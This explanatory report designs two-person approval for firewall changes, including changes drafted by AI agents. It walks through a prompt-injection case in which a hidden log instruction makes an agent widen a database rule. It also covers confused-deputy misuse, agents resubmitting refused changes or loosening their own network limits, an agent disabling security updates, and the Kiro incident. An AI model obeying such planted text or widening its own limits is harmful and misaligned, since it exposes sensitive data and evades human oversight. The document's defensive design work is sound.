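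Finally, an approver has to be free to refuse. Someone who reports to the proposer, or whom the proposer picked for being quick to approve, may notice the fault and let it pass. An approver worn down by a long queue of requests from AI agents may do the same. It helps to assign approvers without the proposer's involvement, and to have a manager who accepts a delayed launch when an approver raises a reasonable doubt. A mistaken refusal delays the application team, but if it also gives the approver a reputation for being difficult, that person's next approval will be a less reliable check.

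## Which changes should need two approvals

A second approval takes a reviewer's time and delays the change, even when nothing is wrong with it. Reviewers who must approve everything also have less attention for the few changes that could do lasting damage. A company therefore needs a way to decide which changes justify a second approval.

### A rule for deciding

A second approval pays for itself when

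p × d × L > c

- p is the chance that a change is harmful, among changes that already have one approval.
- d is the share of those harmful changes that the second approver would stop.
- L is the average loss from a harmful change that rollback cannot recover, such as the cost of stolen card numbers.
- c is the cost of the second approval, including the delay.

Suppose p is 1 per cent, d is 0.5 and c is $100. Over 1,000 changes, the company spends $100,000 on second approvals. Ten of the changes are harmful and the second approver stops five, so stopping each one costs $20,000. The second approval is worthwhile if L is more than $20,000, which is c ÷ (p × d).

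The figures for p and d must describe the same set of changes. In the earlier example of correlated misses, the second reviewer stopped 35 per cent of the six faulty drafts that the first let through, or about two. Applying 35 per cent to all 20 faulty drafts would give seven, and would credit the second reviewer with catching faults that the first had already caught.

### What a company can measure

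The time taken by review is the easiest input to measure, because the approval system records how long each request waited and reviewers can note how long they spent on it. The harm caused by the delay is less certain, since a day's wait may not matter if the application isn't ready to launch.

The company can estimate p for honest mistakes by auditing a random sample of past changes. Counting only the changes that engineers later reversed would miss unnoticed faults. The company can estimate d by planting faults.

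For malicious changes, p is largely a guess. If a company has made 10,000 changes and is sure that none was malicious, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence interval). At that rate, with d at 0.5 and a possible loss of $10 million, p × d × L would be $1,500, so a clean record does not show that a $100 approval is wasted.

L is also mostly a guess, since few companies have suffered enough breaches to calculate an average. But the company only needs to know whether L is above the threshold. If a theft from the payments database would cost $10 million, L reaches $20,000 when one harmful rule in 500 leads to a theft. People who know the network may be able to judge whether the risk is higher than one in 500.

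### Five changes

The table applies the rule to five kinds of change. All the figures are invented.

| Change | p | d | L | p × d × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary block on an attacking address | 5% | 0.5 | $1,000 | $25 | $2,100 |
| Rule allowing access to the payments database | 1% | 0.5 | $100,000 | $500 | $100 |
| New path between two segments | 2% | 0.5 | $30,000 | $300 | $100 |
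| Change to the firewall's own management access | 1% | 0.5 | $500,000 | $2,500 | $100 |
| Removal of logging | 2% | 0.5 | $40,000 | $400 | $100 |

Only the temporary block should go ahead without a second approval. The cost of requiring one here includes $2,000 of damage that the attack would do while the engineer waited. The company can keep L low by limiting the block to one address and one hour, and by listing addresses that nobody may block this way. Without that list, an attacker who forges the source address on packets could trick the company into blocking its own bank.

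The second row covers every rule that allows access to the payments database, because the company must choose the level of approval before anyone knows whether a draft rule is too broad. If only rules that looked dangerous needed two approvals, the mistyped /16 would get the extra review only if someone had already noticed the mistake.

The result for a new path depends most on the details. At these values of p and d, the second approval is worth its cost if L is above $10,000. L might be lower for a path between two test networks without real data, but machines in the second network may be able to connect to others, so the company has to consider everything an intruder could reach from there.

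A mistake in management access can lock engineers out, which timed rollback can usually fix. It can also expose the firewall's login page to thousands of machines. Anyone who then takes control of the firewall can rewrite all its rules and bypass the approval system. L should therefore be at least as high as it is for the most sensitive system behind the firewall.

Turning firewall logging back on cannot recreate the records missed while it was off. If an intruder was active during the gap, the company may be unable to work out what was taken. Removing logging doesn't open a path through the firewall, and an engineer may have a good reason for it, such as a faulty log that is filling the disk.

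The company can use the same calculation to decide whether a change needs any prior approval. Removing the canteen-menu rule probably doesn't, because the expected loss may be less than the cost of a reviewer's time. Changes would then fall into three tiers, requiring no prior approval, one approval or two.

### Why "open" and "close" make poor tiers

A simpler policy would require two approvals to open access and one to close it. This is right for many changes, but "open" and "close" describe the edit and can misdescribe its effect. In the earlier example of two conflicting changes, deleting rule 200 would count as "close", although the deletion, together with rule 300, exposed the payments database.

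Closing access can also do harm that rollback cannot undo, as when a hospital loses its medication system or a caller cannot reach an ambulance. It can even reduce security. If an engineer blocks traffic between the firewall and the server that stores its logs, the change counts as closing access, but the company loses the logs just as if it had turned off logging.

Approval tiers work better if they depend on a change's effect on the whole network. The company can label its sensitive systems in advance and require two approvals for any change that lets more machines reach them, cuts off an essential service, or alters management access or monitoring. Software can compare which machines can reach each system before and after a proposed change, though someone still has to label the systems correctly.

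### How small changes add up to a large one

Companies may also set tiers by size. Suppose a rule needs a second approval only if it covers more than 256 addresses. The mistyped rule for 65,536 addresses would need one, but an engineer could get the same access without one by submitting 256 separate rules that each cover 256 addresses.

DORA's *Accelerate* (2019), a report on how organisations deliver software, suggests similar automatic limits, such as blocking any change that would raise computing costs above a threshold. Someone could evade that limit too by splitting the change into smaller ones. Engineers also have honest reasons to split their work, since the report notes that small sets of changes are easier to review. A dishonest proposer who splits a change to stay under a size limit can therefore claim to be following good practice.

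The system should therefore add up the effect of related changes, whoever submits them. If it counts the addresses newly given access to the payments database over 30 days, the second request for 256 addresses triggers the extra approval. Someone could still add 256 addresses every 30 days without triggering it, or about 3,000 in a year. Counting from the last configuration that two people approved prevents this, because the total does not reset every 30 days.

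A count for one destination can still miss a path built in stages. One change might let office computers reach a reporting server, and another might let the reporting server reach the payments database. Office computers still can't connect directly to the database, but an intruder who takes over the reporting server can use it to get from one to the other. The reachability comparison has to include these indirect routes.

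### The case against heavy approval

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google Cloud, has published the best-known evidence against heavy approval processes. Its 2019 survey grouped respondents by how often they released software, how long changes took to reach users, how quickly they restored service after a failure and what share of changes failed. Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from a senior manager or an external body such as a change board.

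DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It did find support for the idea that extra approvals slow teams down and lead them to release changes less often and in larger batches, which have a greater impact when something goes wrong. Organisations often respond to failures by adding approvals, creating what DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes as a vicious cycle. DORA also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

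Slow approvals can encourage the overly broad rules that reviewers are supposed to catch. If each approval takes a week, an engineer will save up ten rules and submit them together, which makes every rule harder to review. The application team may also request all of 10.20.0.0/16 so that it won't have to come back when it adds servers.

Other evidence supports this. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed technology changes at financial firms and found change boards largely ineffective as a control, according to Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

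AI tools are making the delays worse. DORA's *ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) warns that testing and change approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster, according to @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった?」 コーディング/開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026). Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports that teams in a JetBrains survey said the volume of AI-generated changes slowed reviews.

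LinearB, which sells tools for measuring software teams, analysed 2.7 million proposed code changes from 253 organisations. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that changes made by AI agents waited more than five times as long for review as other changes. These figures concern software code, but the time needed to review firewall changes also grows with their number. If each review takes 15 minutes, two approvals for each of 20 daily changes take ten hours of reviewers' time a day. If agents doubled the number of changes, the team would need to find another ten hours a day or read less carefully.

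### A distant board and a competent colleague

DORA objects to approval from outside the team. It agrees that no one should control a change from start to finish, and recommends that a teammate approve each change with the help of automated tests. In the decision rule, a board that meets weekly and reads summaries has a high c and a low d. A second network engineer who reads the exact firewall rule within the hour has a much lower c and is more likely to find a fault. The survey did not compare approval by one such engineer with approval by two.

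The survey's design also limits what it can show about boards. DORA recruited respondents through email lists, online promotions and social media, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that the sample was probably limited to organisations already familiar with the methods it studies. The survey also collected data at one point in time, so it can show which practices and results occur together but not which caused the other. If organisations add approvals after failures, as DORA observes, poor performance may be a cause as well as a result of heavy approval.

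Part of the 2.6 figure may also follow from the way DORA defines performance. A board that takes a week to approve a change delays its release to users, which counts against the organisation even if its changes are safer. The finding on failure rates avoids this problem, but respondents reported those rates in broad bands, one of which covered 0 to 15 per cent. An organisation that cut its failures from 12 per cent to 4 per cent would have given the same answer before and after. A rule that exposed the payments database without anyone noticing would probably not be counted as a failure.

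None of this is evidence that boards work. Their delays are easy to measure, and anyone who wants to keep a board should be able to point to faults it has stopped. The case for a second competent reviewer is better but still depends on the value of d. A company could test it by randomly assigning similar changes one or two approvals and auditing them later. In the $100 example, with 1,000 changes in each group, about ten harmful changes would get through with one approval and five with two, a difference too small to rule out chance. Planting faults for reviewers to catch would give an answer sooner.

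DORA's guidance also supports tiers. It lists treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommends flagging high-risk changes for additional scrutiny. Dual control for the payments database fits that advice, provided the company does not also require it for low-risk changes.

### When waiting does more harm

In an emergency, c includes the damage done while the second approver reads the change. Suppose p × d × L is $500, the review itself costs $100, and the approver needs 20 minutes. That leaves $400 to cover the delay, so the second approval costs more than it saves if the delay costs over $20 a minute. If the approver can respond in five minutes, the threshold rises to $80 a minute. Faster approval therefore means fewer cases need an exception, and DORA advises making the ordinary process fast and reliable enough for emergency changes too.

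NIST has changed its advice on such cases. In Revision 4 of its catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, it told organisations not to require dual authorization when public and environmental safety needed an immediate response. A US defence requirement for databases, reproduced by STIG Viewer (2012), explained that the second approval could be delayed. In Revision 5, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), NIST instead tells organisations to "consider the risk" of using dual authorization in these situations, as myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* shows.

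The older wording gave a clear exemption, while the newer one leaves organisations to weigh the risks of delay against those of letting one person act alone. A hospital might require two approvals to open a new path to its medication system but let one engineer restore a path that had worked an hour earlier. Both versions concern public and environmental safety, so an application team can't use either to skip approval because its launch date is close.

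### How emergency access should work

Emergency access is a logged route that lets one person act without the second approval. NIST's Revision 4 has a separate control for "audited override" of access rules, under conditions that the organisation sets. For a firewall, the arrangement needs four limits:

- **Narrow scope.** The engineer can take only certain actions, such as blocking an attacking address or restoring a path that two people approved earlier. The emergency account cannot change the list of approvers or turn off logging.
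- **Expiry.** The engineer's access ends after a short time, perhaps an hour. The rule needs its own time limit, because logging the engineer out does not remove it from the firewall.
- **Alerts.** The system immediately notifies people outside the engineer's team, through a channel that the engineer cannot switch off.
- **Prompt second review.** Someone who was not involved examines the change within hours and decides whether to keep, correct or remove it.

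Automatic expiry suits most emergency rules but can be dangerous if the emergency continues. Removing a block could let an attacker back in, and removing a restored path could cut off the hospital again. For these changes, the system should keep calling reviewers until one of them decides.

An intruder with a stolen account will also look for the emergency route, because it lets one person make a change alone. The alert gives the company a chance to respond, but the intruder can copy data out within a minute. The emergency account should therefore be unable to open new access to the payments database, even if this occasionally delays a legitimate repair.

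### How the exception becomes routine

Emergency access tends to spread when it is much faster than ordinary approval. A team that faces a two-day wait describes its launch as urgent and gets the rule in two minutes. Nothing bad happens, so other teams do the same. At Optus, Nokia staff classified planned firewall work as urgent, which helped it avoid a deeper review.

The later review then becomes weaker too, because by the time the second person sees the rule, an application depends on it and would break if the rule were refused. Reviewers who receive ten alerts a day may also stop treating any of them as unusual.

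In the $100 example, a second approver stops one harmful change for every 200 changes reviewed. If engineers use emergency access 20 times a year, the company can expect to let one harmful change through every ten years. At 200 times a year, it can expect to let one through every year, unless the later review finds it before it does damage.

A company can watch for this drift by tracking how often each team uses emergency access and how many of those uses reviewers later judge to have been real emergencies. If one team accounts for most of the false emergencies, its manager should find out why. If every team has them, ordinary approval is probably too slow, and stricter emergency rules will encourage engineers to find another way around it.

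## Who counts as the two when an agent proposes the change

Suppose two people must agree to any rule that opens access to the payments database, and an engineer asks an AI agent to write one. The agent reads the application team's ticket, drafts the rule and submits it for approval, and one colleague approves it. The log lists two names, the agent's and the colleague's. Whether the change meets the two-person requirement depends on how the company counts the agent.

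### Three readings

The person who gives an agent its task is its operator. A company can count the agent in three ways:

| Reading | The two who agree | Fewest people who have judged the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| Extension of its operator | The operator, through the agent, and a second person | 1 |
| Party of its own | The agent and one person | 1 |
| No vote | Two people | 2 |

If the agent is an extension of its operator, like a text editor, its draft is the operator's proposal and somebody else has to approve it. If the agent is a party of its own, its draft counts as one of the two agreements, and a single human approval is enough, even if it comes from the operator. If the agent has no vote, two people have to approve its draft. The operator can be one of them if the company would also let a human proposer count as one of the two.

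The last column gives a minimum because not all operators read what their agents produce. An operator who typed "connect the new servers to payments" has agreed to a goal that a rule for either 10.20.4.0/24 or the broader 10.20.0.0/16 would meet.

### Whether the agent can be one of the two

Counting the agent as one of the two parties means that one person reviews each change instead of two. Defenders of this arrangement can cite Saltzer and Schroeder, who included programs among the possible holders of a key, and the PCI Security Standards Council, whose definition of dual control refers to entities that are "usually persons". The arrangement must still serve the purposes of dual control, which are to stop insider abuse, catch mistakes and establish who is accountable.

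Dual control fails against an insider when the agent's operator also approves the change, because one person then controls both decisions even if the agent has its own account. An engineer who wants a path into the database can tell the agent to draft the change, give a false business reason and approve the result. A human partner might refuse or report the request. An agent may refuse too, but the engineer can reword the task and try again.

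Defenders can answer that the operator should not be allowed to approve. That closes the gap, but the two parties are then the operator and the approver, so the company is in effect treating the agent as an extension of its operator again. Some changes also have no operator. If an agent looks for unused rules every night and proposes deleting them, the approver is the only person involved.

To count as a second check against honest mistakes, the agent's agreement would have to catch faults that the approver misses. An agent that agrees with a rule it has just written adds no second review. A separate model that reviews the draft raises different questions. The best argument for counting the agent is that agents may write fewer faulty drafts. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 drafts were faulty. One careful reviewer let six through, and two whose misses were correlated at r = 0.5 let 3.9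 through. One reviewer, who misses 30% of faults, would do as well as those two if only 13 of the agent's 1,000 drafts were faulty, since 13 × 0.3 = 3.9.

A company could test that by auditing a sample of the agent's drafts. If the agent passed, and reviewers read its work as carefully as a colleague's, the company would have a reason to require fewer approvals where honest mistakes are the only concern, but not to relax its protection against insiders.

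Counting an agent as one of the two weakens accountability because its log entry identifies software, which nobody can discipline or take to court. The log could also name whoever launched the agent, but that person would then be the accountable party, and the agent would still not count as one of the two.

Two keys help only if their holders judge separately, so Saltzer and Schroeder's principle does not support the argument. A program that another team runs to block any rule touching a forbidden destination could hold a key. An agent that takes its instructions from the approver, or its facts from the ticket the approver reads, could not, because its judgment would depend on the approver or on the same source.

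### The Kiro dispute

In December 2025 an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. It became the best-known dispute over an agent that acted with its operator's permissions, though it did not involve firewalls. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises Amazon's replies and the Financial Times report of February 2026, which relied on unnamed sources. Amazon also published its own statement.

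| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| December interruption | Lasted 13 hours | "Extremely limited", one service in one of 39 regions |
| Role of Kiro, AWS's AI coding tool | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | A coincidence that AI tools were involved |
| Permissions | The same as the operator's | The engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Second person's approval | Not required, though it normally would be | Added mandatory peer review for production access afterwards |
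| Cause | Engineers let the agent act without intervention | Misconfigured access controls, possible with any tool |
| Second event | Involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | "Entirely false" that it affected AWS |

Both accounts include an interruption to Cost Explorer, an engineer with wide permissions and new safeguards afterwards. They differ on the cause and the second event. Amazon also told reporters that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which leaves open whether something happened elsewhere. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

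An Amazon spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. This does not contradict the Financial Times account, because an engineer could have given that authorisation alone. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. If so, AWS applied that view only in part, since the tools received the operator's permissions but no second person had to approve what they did with them.

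Amazon is right that a misconfigured role is dangerous with any tool. But if a rule had required a second approval, another person would have seen the plan, whether it came from Kiro or the engineer. Nobody outside the company can say whether that person would have stopped it.

The new safeguard is also hard to assess because, as The Stack notes, Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the review covers production access for an agent. "Peer review for production access" could amount to dual control only if it means that a colleague approves each change. The phrase could also mean that a colleague approves the engineer's access, which an agent could then use to make any change.

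### When the operator has not read the draft

Treating the agent as an extension of its operator protects against a malicious operator, who still needs a second person's approval. It works less well against mistakes, because it assumes the operator has judged the change, which he or she may not have done. In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96 per cent did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48 per cent always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells code-scanning software, so it has an interest in such findings, and software developers are not network engineers. Still, the gap suggests that distrust alone does not ensure that people check an AI's work.

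If the operator has not read the payments rule, the second person is its only reader. In the example with 20 faulty drafts, six get through instead of 3.9. Accountability is also weaker, because the operator can truthfully deny having seen the rule. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, warns that agents running commands with a user's authorisation undermine non-repudiation, the ability to prove that a particular person took an action.

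The company can fix this by requiring the operator to open the exact draft and confirm it. The operator then counts as one of the two approvers because he or she has judged the rule, and in practice the agent has no vote.

Giving the agent no vote also helps against an intruder who controls it, because the intruder then needs two compromised approvers instead of one. In the earlier example of 20 possible approvers, this cuts the intruder's chance of success from about 33 per cent to 6 per cent.

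The drawback of requiring two human approvals is the reviewing time, which grows with every draft an agent submits. NIST warns of consent fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Attackers exploit the same habit by sending login prompts until the victim accepts one. If a company requires two human approvals for every draft, both reviewers may approve by reflex. It should require them only for changes that could cause enough loss to justify the reviewing time, as it would for drafts written by people.

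NIST also mentions approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a set of an agent's actions in advance. Two people could use such a plan to approve ten related firewall rules in one sitting, provided it contains the exact rules. If it listed only goals, the agent would choose the address ranges.

### What official documents require

Six cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The guidance advises organisations to prevent agents from taking high-impact actions without prior human approval, and treats human review as particularly important when an action is hard to reverse.

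The agencies list system resets, the deletion of critical records and network egress (traffic leaving a network) as examples of actions that need a human checkpoint. A firewall rule that opens an outbound path is close to the egress example. The payments rule concerns internal traffic, but it also needs a checkpoint, because nobody can recall stolen card numbers.

System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. If an agent rated its own changes, one wrong rating could let a change through without approval, much as the Optus firewall work missed a deeper review because Nokia had labelled it "no impact".

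The agencies call for human approval but do not specify how many people must approve, so an engineer who launched an agent could apparently give the only approval. They recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and add a human to that consensus for high stakes. This resembles counting agents as parties, although the agencies do not describe it as dual control. If several agents read the same misleading ticket, they may well agree, leaving the human as the only real check.

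The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that advice would bar agents from work on the payments firewall, unless drafting a rule for people to judge counts as low risk. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated its call for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, but not for firewall changes. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's own output does not count towards the two. The Act's introductory recitals allow the person operating the system to be one of them. Lawmakers can waive the requirement for law enforcement,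 migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

This is the no-vote reading written into law, and a company could adapt it for firewalls by replacing "identification" with "rule". The word "separately" is worth keeping because NIST's entries on dual authorization do not require the two people to judge independently.

The requirement is not yet in force. The obligations for this group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Late technical standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act. Legislators chose a fixed date over a proposal to tie it to the availability of standards, as the law firm Cuatrecasas'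 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

### How a forged ticket becomes a plausible rule

An agent can submit a dangerous rule even when its operator is honest and the agent has no fault in the usual sense. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a ticket, a log file or a web page. A language model receives both its operator's instructions and this material as text, and cannot reliably tell which to obey. Some companies admit the problem may never be solved, according to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*. TechTarget reports that in 2025 a malicious prompt turned up in an Amazon Q extension for a widely used code editor.

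Suppose an intruder controls an office computer at 10.20.9.17 and an employee account that can open tickets. The intruder files a request in the application team's name, with the correct database address and port, and attaches a log of failed connections. Deep in the log, the intruder has inserted an instruction for any software reading the log to write the source as 10.20.0.0/16 and to describe the rule as covering the application servers.

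If the agent follows the passage, the draft will have the right destination, the right port, a real ticket number and a tidy comment. It will also allow connections from the intruder's computer, and the application will still work when the team tests it.

If the agent counts as one of the two parties, the intruder has in effect supplied one of the two approvals and needs to get past only one approver. The same is true if the agent is treated as an extension of an operator who has not read the draft. With two human approvers, either could notice that 65,536 addresses is far too many for 256 servers.

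The intruder can make that harder by openly asking for the wide range in the ticket, with an invented reason. This needs no hidden instructions, and a human proposer might fall for it too. Both approvers would see that the draft matches the ticket, so one of them should confirm the request with the application team, using contact details from somewhere other than the ticket.

An attacker may not need to hide anything if the agent has more authority than the person instructing it. The Five Eyes agencies describe an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. Security specialists call a program misused this way a confused deputy.

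### Proposing without the power to apply

A deceived agent can do less damage if it holds no credential that can apply a change, because a successful injection then produces only a bad draft. *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture in which language models interpret requests, gather evidence and write candidate changes, while separate systems verify, authorise and execute them.

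For the payments firewall, the company would give the agent read-only copies of the rule set and the server inventory, and an account that can only submit drafts. The approval system would accept decisions only from people. The executor would run on a different machine from the agent. The agent's machine would have no network path to the firewall's management address, so a stolen password would be useless from there.

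The separation can still fail if credentials are exposed. NIST notes that organisations often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that an agent trying to finish a task may find forgotten credentials and use them. A saved firewall configuration may contain these, so the company should remove passwords and keys from any copy it gives the agent.

An agent running on an engineer's computer under the engineer's account is a more serious problem. If the engineer is logged in to the approval system, the agent may be able to approve a change as the engineer, and software that checks accounts would accept this as a valid human decision. The company can run the agent in an isolated environment and require approvers to confirm on a separate device, such as the specially secured phone that Google's engineers suggest for risky operations.

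People can also hand over access themselves. Some agents can pause to ask the user for information, a feature called elicitation, and NIST warns that an agent may use it to request credentials. An approver who types a one-time code into the agent's window has given it the power to approve. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, warns against using elicitation for sensitive information, but that warning does not prevent a tired engineer from entering a code.

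The design delays urgent responses, since the agent cannot block an attacking address while everyone is asleep. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between systems that only advise, systems that need human approval and systems that may act automatically within an authorised scope. A company could allow automatic action for narrow, temporary blocks on attacking addresses. A small program with fixed limits should hold that authority and accept requests from the agent, which would still have no firewall credential of its own.

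### Identities, sponsors and copies

To count approvals correctly, the executor needs a record of which accounts belong to agents and who is responsible for each one. NIST's Ryan Galluzzo treats identifying agents and telling them apart from people as a baseline requirement, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys, listing it in a trusted registry and denying access to unlisted agents.

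NIST developed the idea further in ten principles, published on 27 October 2026 in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). According to the summary in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have an identity distinct from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should not be able to alter the record of its actions. Its permissions should also stay separate from its decisions about what to try.

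Under the principles, people should become involved "when the stakes rise", in Biometric Update's words, but the summary gives no number. NIST will use them to guide its coming demonstrations in business and consumer settings, and the project is due to end with a practice guide. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet all ten principles, and the project was still open for comments, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.

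For firewall changes, the registry should name a human sponsor for every agent. The sponsor is responsible for the agent's permissions and for switching it off when nobody needs it. The operator, who may be someone else, is responsible for a particular task. If the sponsor leaves the company, the system should suspend the agent until another person takes over. Sponsoring an agent should not count as approving its changes, because vouching for an agent does not mean agreeing to every rule it later drafts.

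Separate accounts can make one agent look like several approvers. Some agents can start sub-agents for parts of a task, each with its own account, and five copies of one agent could approve one another's drafts in seconds. The copies would probably share the same model, instructions and forged ticket. The executor should therefore not count any agent's approval towards the required two, and should treat an agent, its copies and its sub-agents as one proposer.

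An agent should not choose its approvers either, or keep submitting a refused change until somebody accepts it. Suppose one approver lets a given faulty rule through 30 per cent of the time, and the agent submits five reworded versions to five different people who do not know about the earlier refusals. The chance that at least one says yes is:

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent

If each version needs two approvals and the reviewers' misses are correlated at r = 0.5, a pair lets the rule through 19.5 per cent of the time, and at least one of five attempts gets through about 66 per cent of the time. Requiring two people therefore offers limited protection against an agent that can keep resubmitting. The system should link each new version to the refused one, show approvers the reasons for earlier refusals, and stop accepting versions after two or three refusals until a person has looked into the request.

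### When an agent proposes to loosen its own limits

An agent that drafts firewall rules usually runs behind a firewall. Suppose it runs in 10.60.1.0/28, a range of 16 addresses that can reach only the approval system and the server inventory. It needs a manufacturer's manual from the internet, but the firewall blocks the connection, so the agent drafts a rule that would let its range reach any address on port 443, the standard HTTPS port.

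The request may be reasonable, but the same rule would let the agent send the company's entire rule set to an outsider if a forged ticket later deceived it. Counting the agent as one of the two would be most dangerous here, because the agent would supply half of the agreement needed to loosen its own limits.

Software built to finish tasks will tend to propose removing whatever blocks those tasks, even if it has no goal of escaping. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and switches off security updates to avoid restarts. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems.

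The agencies would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Their rule still permits the agent's draft, because a proposal that people must approve is not a modification. A company could forbid the draft too, but then it might never learn that a badly designed restriction was blocking useful work. It is better for the agent to report the failed connection, with the address, port and time, and for a person to write the rule. The engineer can then allow one of the manufacturer's addresses for one hour, whereas the agent's draft would have allowed the whole internet indefinitely.

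Two people should still approve the engineer's rule. At least one should come from outside the operator's team, because an operator with a stalled task has a reason to approve it.

Some changes loosen an agent's limits without mentioning its addresses. For example, if an agent can already reach an internal server that stores software updates, a later rule that lets that server connect to any website may give the agent a route to the internet. The reachability comparison should therefore cover each agent's machine as well as the company's sensitive systems. The company should apply the same treatment when one agent proposes a change to another's limits, because otherwise two agents could loosen each other's limits.

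Besides firewall rules, those limits include the list of approvers, the agent's registry entry, the tiers that decide how many approvals a change needs, and the logs of the agent's actions. The Five Eyes agencies advise keeping agents in environments where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. Emergency access should not cover changes to any of these limits, since blocking an agent overnight normally means losing only a night's work.

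## What approvers check, and whether software can be one of them

Two people can both approve a dangerous rule drafted by an agent if nothing they see shows what the rule would do. A ticket number, a tidy comment and a fluent explanation look much the same whether the draft is good or bad. Approvers therefore need evidence that does not come from the agent, and software can produce much of it by calculating which machines a change would connect. A second language model can also review the draft, but whether its opinion could replace a person's is a separate question.

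### What an approver needs to see

The table lists six kinds of evidence, with the mistyped payments rule as the agent's draft.

| Evidence | Where it should come from | For the payments rule |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | The application team's ticket | 256 servers need the database on port 5432 |
| Exact change | The data behind the digest | New rule 100 allows TCP from 10.20.0.0/16 to 10.50.8.10, port 5432 |
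| Effect on reachability | A program that compares the network before and after | 65,536 addresses gain access, 65,280 more than the team asked for |
| Checks run | The checking software's own log | The syntax is valid and the application connects; nobody tried an address outside the request |
| Rollback plan | The proposer, with a test result | Restore version 41, then end database sessions from outside 10.20.4.0/24 |
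| What the agent did not examine | The log of files and systems it opened | The server inventory and the second firewall on the path |

The last row is the easiest to forget. An agent can list what it read, but a log of its tool use is more reliable. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models in network and computer operations, treats that log as one of the agent's main outputs because an assessor can use it to judge whether the evidence justifies the proposed action. If the log shows that the agent never opened the server inventory, the agent cannot have checked which machines use the addresses in its rule.

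### Why a line-by-line difference can mislead

Review tools commonly show a change as lines added and removed. The mistyped draft adds one line to version 41, as the correct draft would, and the two lines differ by three characters. A reader can see the fault only by working out how many machines "/16" covers.

A program can do that work by matching the newly allowed addresses with the company's inventory. With invented figures, the approver might see this:

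| Machines that could newly reach the payments database | Number | Requested |
|---|---|---|
| Application servers | 256 | Yes |
| Office computers | 3,100 | No |
| Meeting-room screens | 140 | No |
| Addresses not in use | 62,040 | No |

An approver who knows nothing about address ranges can still ask why a meeting-room screen needs access to card numbers. The list also helps when the fault is outside the changed lines. In the earlier example of two conflicting changes, the text difference for one change showed only a deleted block that looked redundant, and the danger lay in another rule.

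Two recent experiments suggest that the text of a change is a poor guide to its effect. In *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026), Protogeros, Asadli and colleagues damaged working configurations to create 231 faulty networks. On average, the damage altered 0.44 per cent of the configuration lines but 6.82 per cent of the network's properties, such as which routers could reach which addresses. In the worst case, it altered nearly half of the properties. The researchers chose faults that disrupt something, so ordinary edits probably have smaller effects.

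*NetConfArena* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scored agents' configuration changes from 0 to 1 for similarity to a reference answer. The model Qwen3-32B scored 0.68 with or without extended reasoning, but it completed 42 per cent of its tasks with the reasoning and only 23 per cent without it.

### Why the agent's own summary comes last

An agent's summary can help an approver find the important parts of a long change, but it is weak evidence that the change is right. If the agent misread the ticket, its summary will probably repeat the mistake. A forged ticket that influenced the draft can also influence the summary.

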